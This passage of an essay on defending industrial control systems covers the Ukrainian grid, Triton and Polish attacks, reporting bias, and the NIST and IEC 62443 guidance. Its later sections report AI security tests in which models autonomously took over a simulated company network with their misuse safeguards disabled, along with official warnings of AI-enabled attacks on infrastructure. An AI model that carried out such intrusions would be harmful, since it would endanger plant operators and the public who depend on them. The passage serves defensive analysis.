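In December 2015, intruders at three Ukrainian electricity distributors used the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also hampered the response by damaging the devices that connected the control centres to the substations and flooding a call centre with calls. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which was possible because the breakers could still be operated without the network.

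In 2017, the Triton malware attacked the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, the layer meant to work when all others have failed. Engineers could reprogram the system over a network when its physical key switch was set to allow it, and someone had left the switch in that position. The intruders installed their own code, but a routine self-check found a mismatch between the system's redundant processors, and the plant shut down safely. This stopped the attack, although the self-check was designed to catch equipment faults. An earlier shutdown that year had been mistaken for an ordinary equipment failure, much like the stoppage at the smaller Polish plant.

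The float switch in the tank example would have the same vulnerability if engineers could adjust it over the network. Its sensor would still be independent, but an attacker on the network could change its settings.

### What incident reports leave out

None of these incidents gives a miss rate, because nobody knows how many similar attacks failed. Suppose a stack stops 99 of 100 attacks, and owners disclose every successful attack but only one in 50 of those they stop. The public then hears of one successful attack and about two stopped ones, which suggests a miss rate of 33% instead of 1%. The large Polish heat plant is a rare published case of a defence that stopped most of an attack, and it became public as part of a much bigger campaign.

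Other omissions make defences look better than they are. Companies may record attacks as accidents, as nearly happened at the smaller heat plant. Attackers also destroy evidence. At the farms, they reset every gateway CERT Polska analysed, so no complete logs survived.

The incidents provide even less evidence about learned detectors. No learned detector is known to have helped stop these attacks, but few of the plants are known to have had one. The harm was limited by manual work, backups, decoy files, a hardware self-check and equipment that could run without its remote connection. These cases support having such defences, but don't show whether a learned detector would have warned earlier.

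### Two sets of advice on separation

Engineers can turn to two widely used guides to avoid such shared failures. NIST SP 800-82, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends defence in depth for industrial systems. Its third revision (2023) groups the layers into security management, physical security, network security, hardware security and software security. Under IEC 62443, an international series of standards, owners divide the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the "conduits" through which the zones communicate. Safety equipment belongs in its own zone. If it can't be separated, the owner has to treat the whole shared zone as safety-related.

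The two approaches expose different mistakes. A list of layers shows an owner that a firewall doesn't replace a locked cabinet or a software update. A map of zones and conduits is better for finding an unexpected path, such as the private mobile network in Poland, if somebody includes that network on the map. But the farms often had separate internal networks, with the same device controlling the borders between them. An owner also has to check who can change the rules at each border, and whether one stolen password would open several of them.

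In more specific advice after the attack, CERT Polska told plants to treat a private mobile network like the internet if they can't verify its security, and to stop devices on it from contacting each other unless they need to. It also recommended permitting only the connections a plant requires and watching for departures from that pattern. A traffic detector should work well there, because unusual connections are easier to recognise when few are permitted. The plant would still need to protect the detector from the administrator account that controls the network.

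Neither guide gives a measured conditional miss rate for any combination of detectors. The guides help owners find shared equipment and access, but two detectors in well-separated zones can still both miss a slow drift.

### Whether layers still make attacks expensive

IEC 62443 also grades protection by the attacker it should withstand, from someone who causes a breach by accident to a skilled group with extensive resources. This grading assumes that skill is scarce. In 2026, AI systems that can carry out attacks on their own made that assumption much weaker.

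In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers gave it stronger protection than earlier test networks and did not plant a route for an intruder to find. The two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes.

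No security team was watching during the test, so it doesn't measure how the models would perform against a monitored stack. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Earlier in the year, AISI had noted that its test networks also had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network, so the result doesn't show whether the models could also keep false readings consistent with a water balance.

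Layers deter attackers less when each attempt is cheaper. Suppose a stack stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts and attempts are independent, so an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average to succeed. Success then costs an average of $50 million if a human team spends $50,000 on each attempt, but $168,000 if each attempt costs $168. If 30 plants run the same stack and an attack that works on one works on all of them, the latter cost falls to $5,600 per plant.

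But an attacker can make those 1,000 attempts only if nobody reacts to them. If the plant raises an alarm at the first few and the staff respond by changing passwords or closing remote access, the attacker has to start again against a different defence. When attempts take little effort, barriers that only block an intruder become less useful and alarms that lead to a response become more useful. An attacker with an accurate copy of the stack could still make the failed attempts in private, as the program in *Baiting AI* does.

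The price of a test also depends heavily on the model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that tests of equal length on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. These prices are per test, not per successful attack, so a cheaper model that fails more often may save an attacker less than they suggest.

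Reports from outside the laboratory point to more attacks rather than new kinds of attack. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap models, and the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Its chief executive had warned on 3 November that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). The factory passwords and unprotected logins in Poland are weaknesses of this sort.

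CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the program that destroyed files at the manufacturing company in the Polish attack. That part was meant to save time by overwriting only some of each file, but it was slower than overwriting everything. The attack happened a year before the Zero Energy test, so it is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), and the FBI did not say how many incidents there had been. The warning therefore shows that such campaigns exist, but not how often they get through a layered defence or whether any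 reached a physical process.

*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain these attacks automatically. Speed is a good reason to do so, since an automated attacker doesn't wait for an operator to respond. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that an NCSC official argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. In a plant, one likely reason is that a mistaken defensive action can stop the process, whereas an attacker who makes a mistake loses only one attempt.

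Containment in a plant is a fallback, and triggering it by mistake does the same harm as triggering any other fallback by mistake. Wrongly isolating an office laptop inconveniences one person, but isolating a wind farm cuts the grid operator off from it, which is what the attackers in Poland achieved. Those farms could tolerate the loss of contact because they kept generating on their own. The owner of a plant that needs outside instructions every few minutes would have to give it a safe way to run alone before letting software cut the connection.
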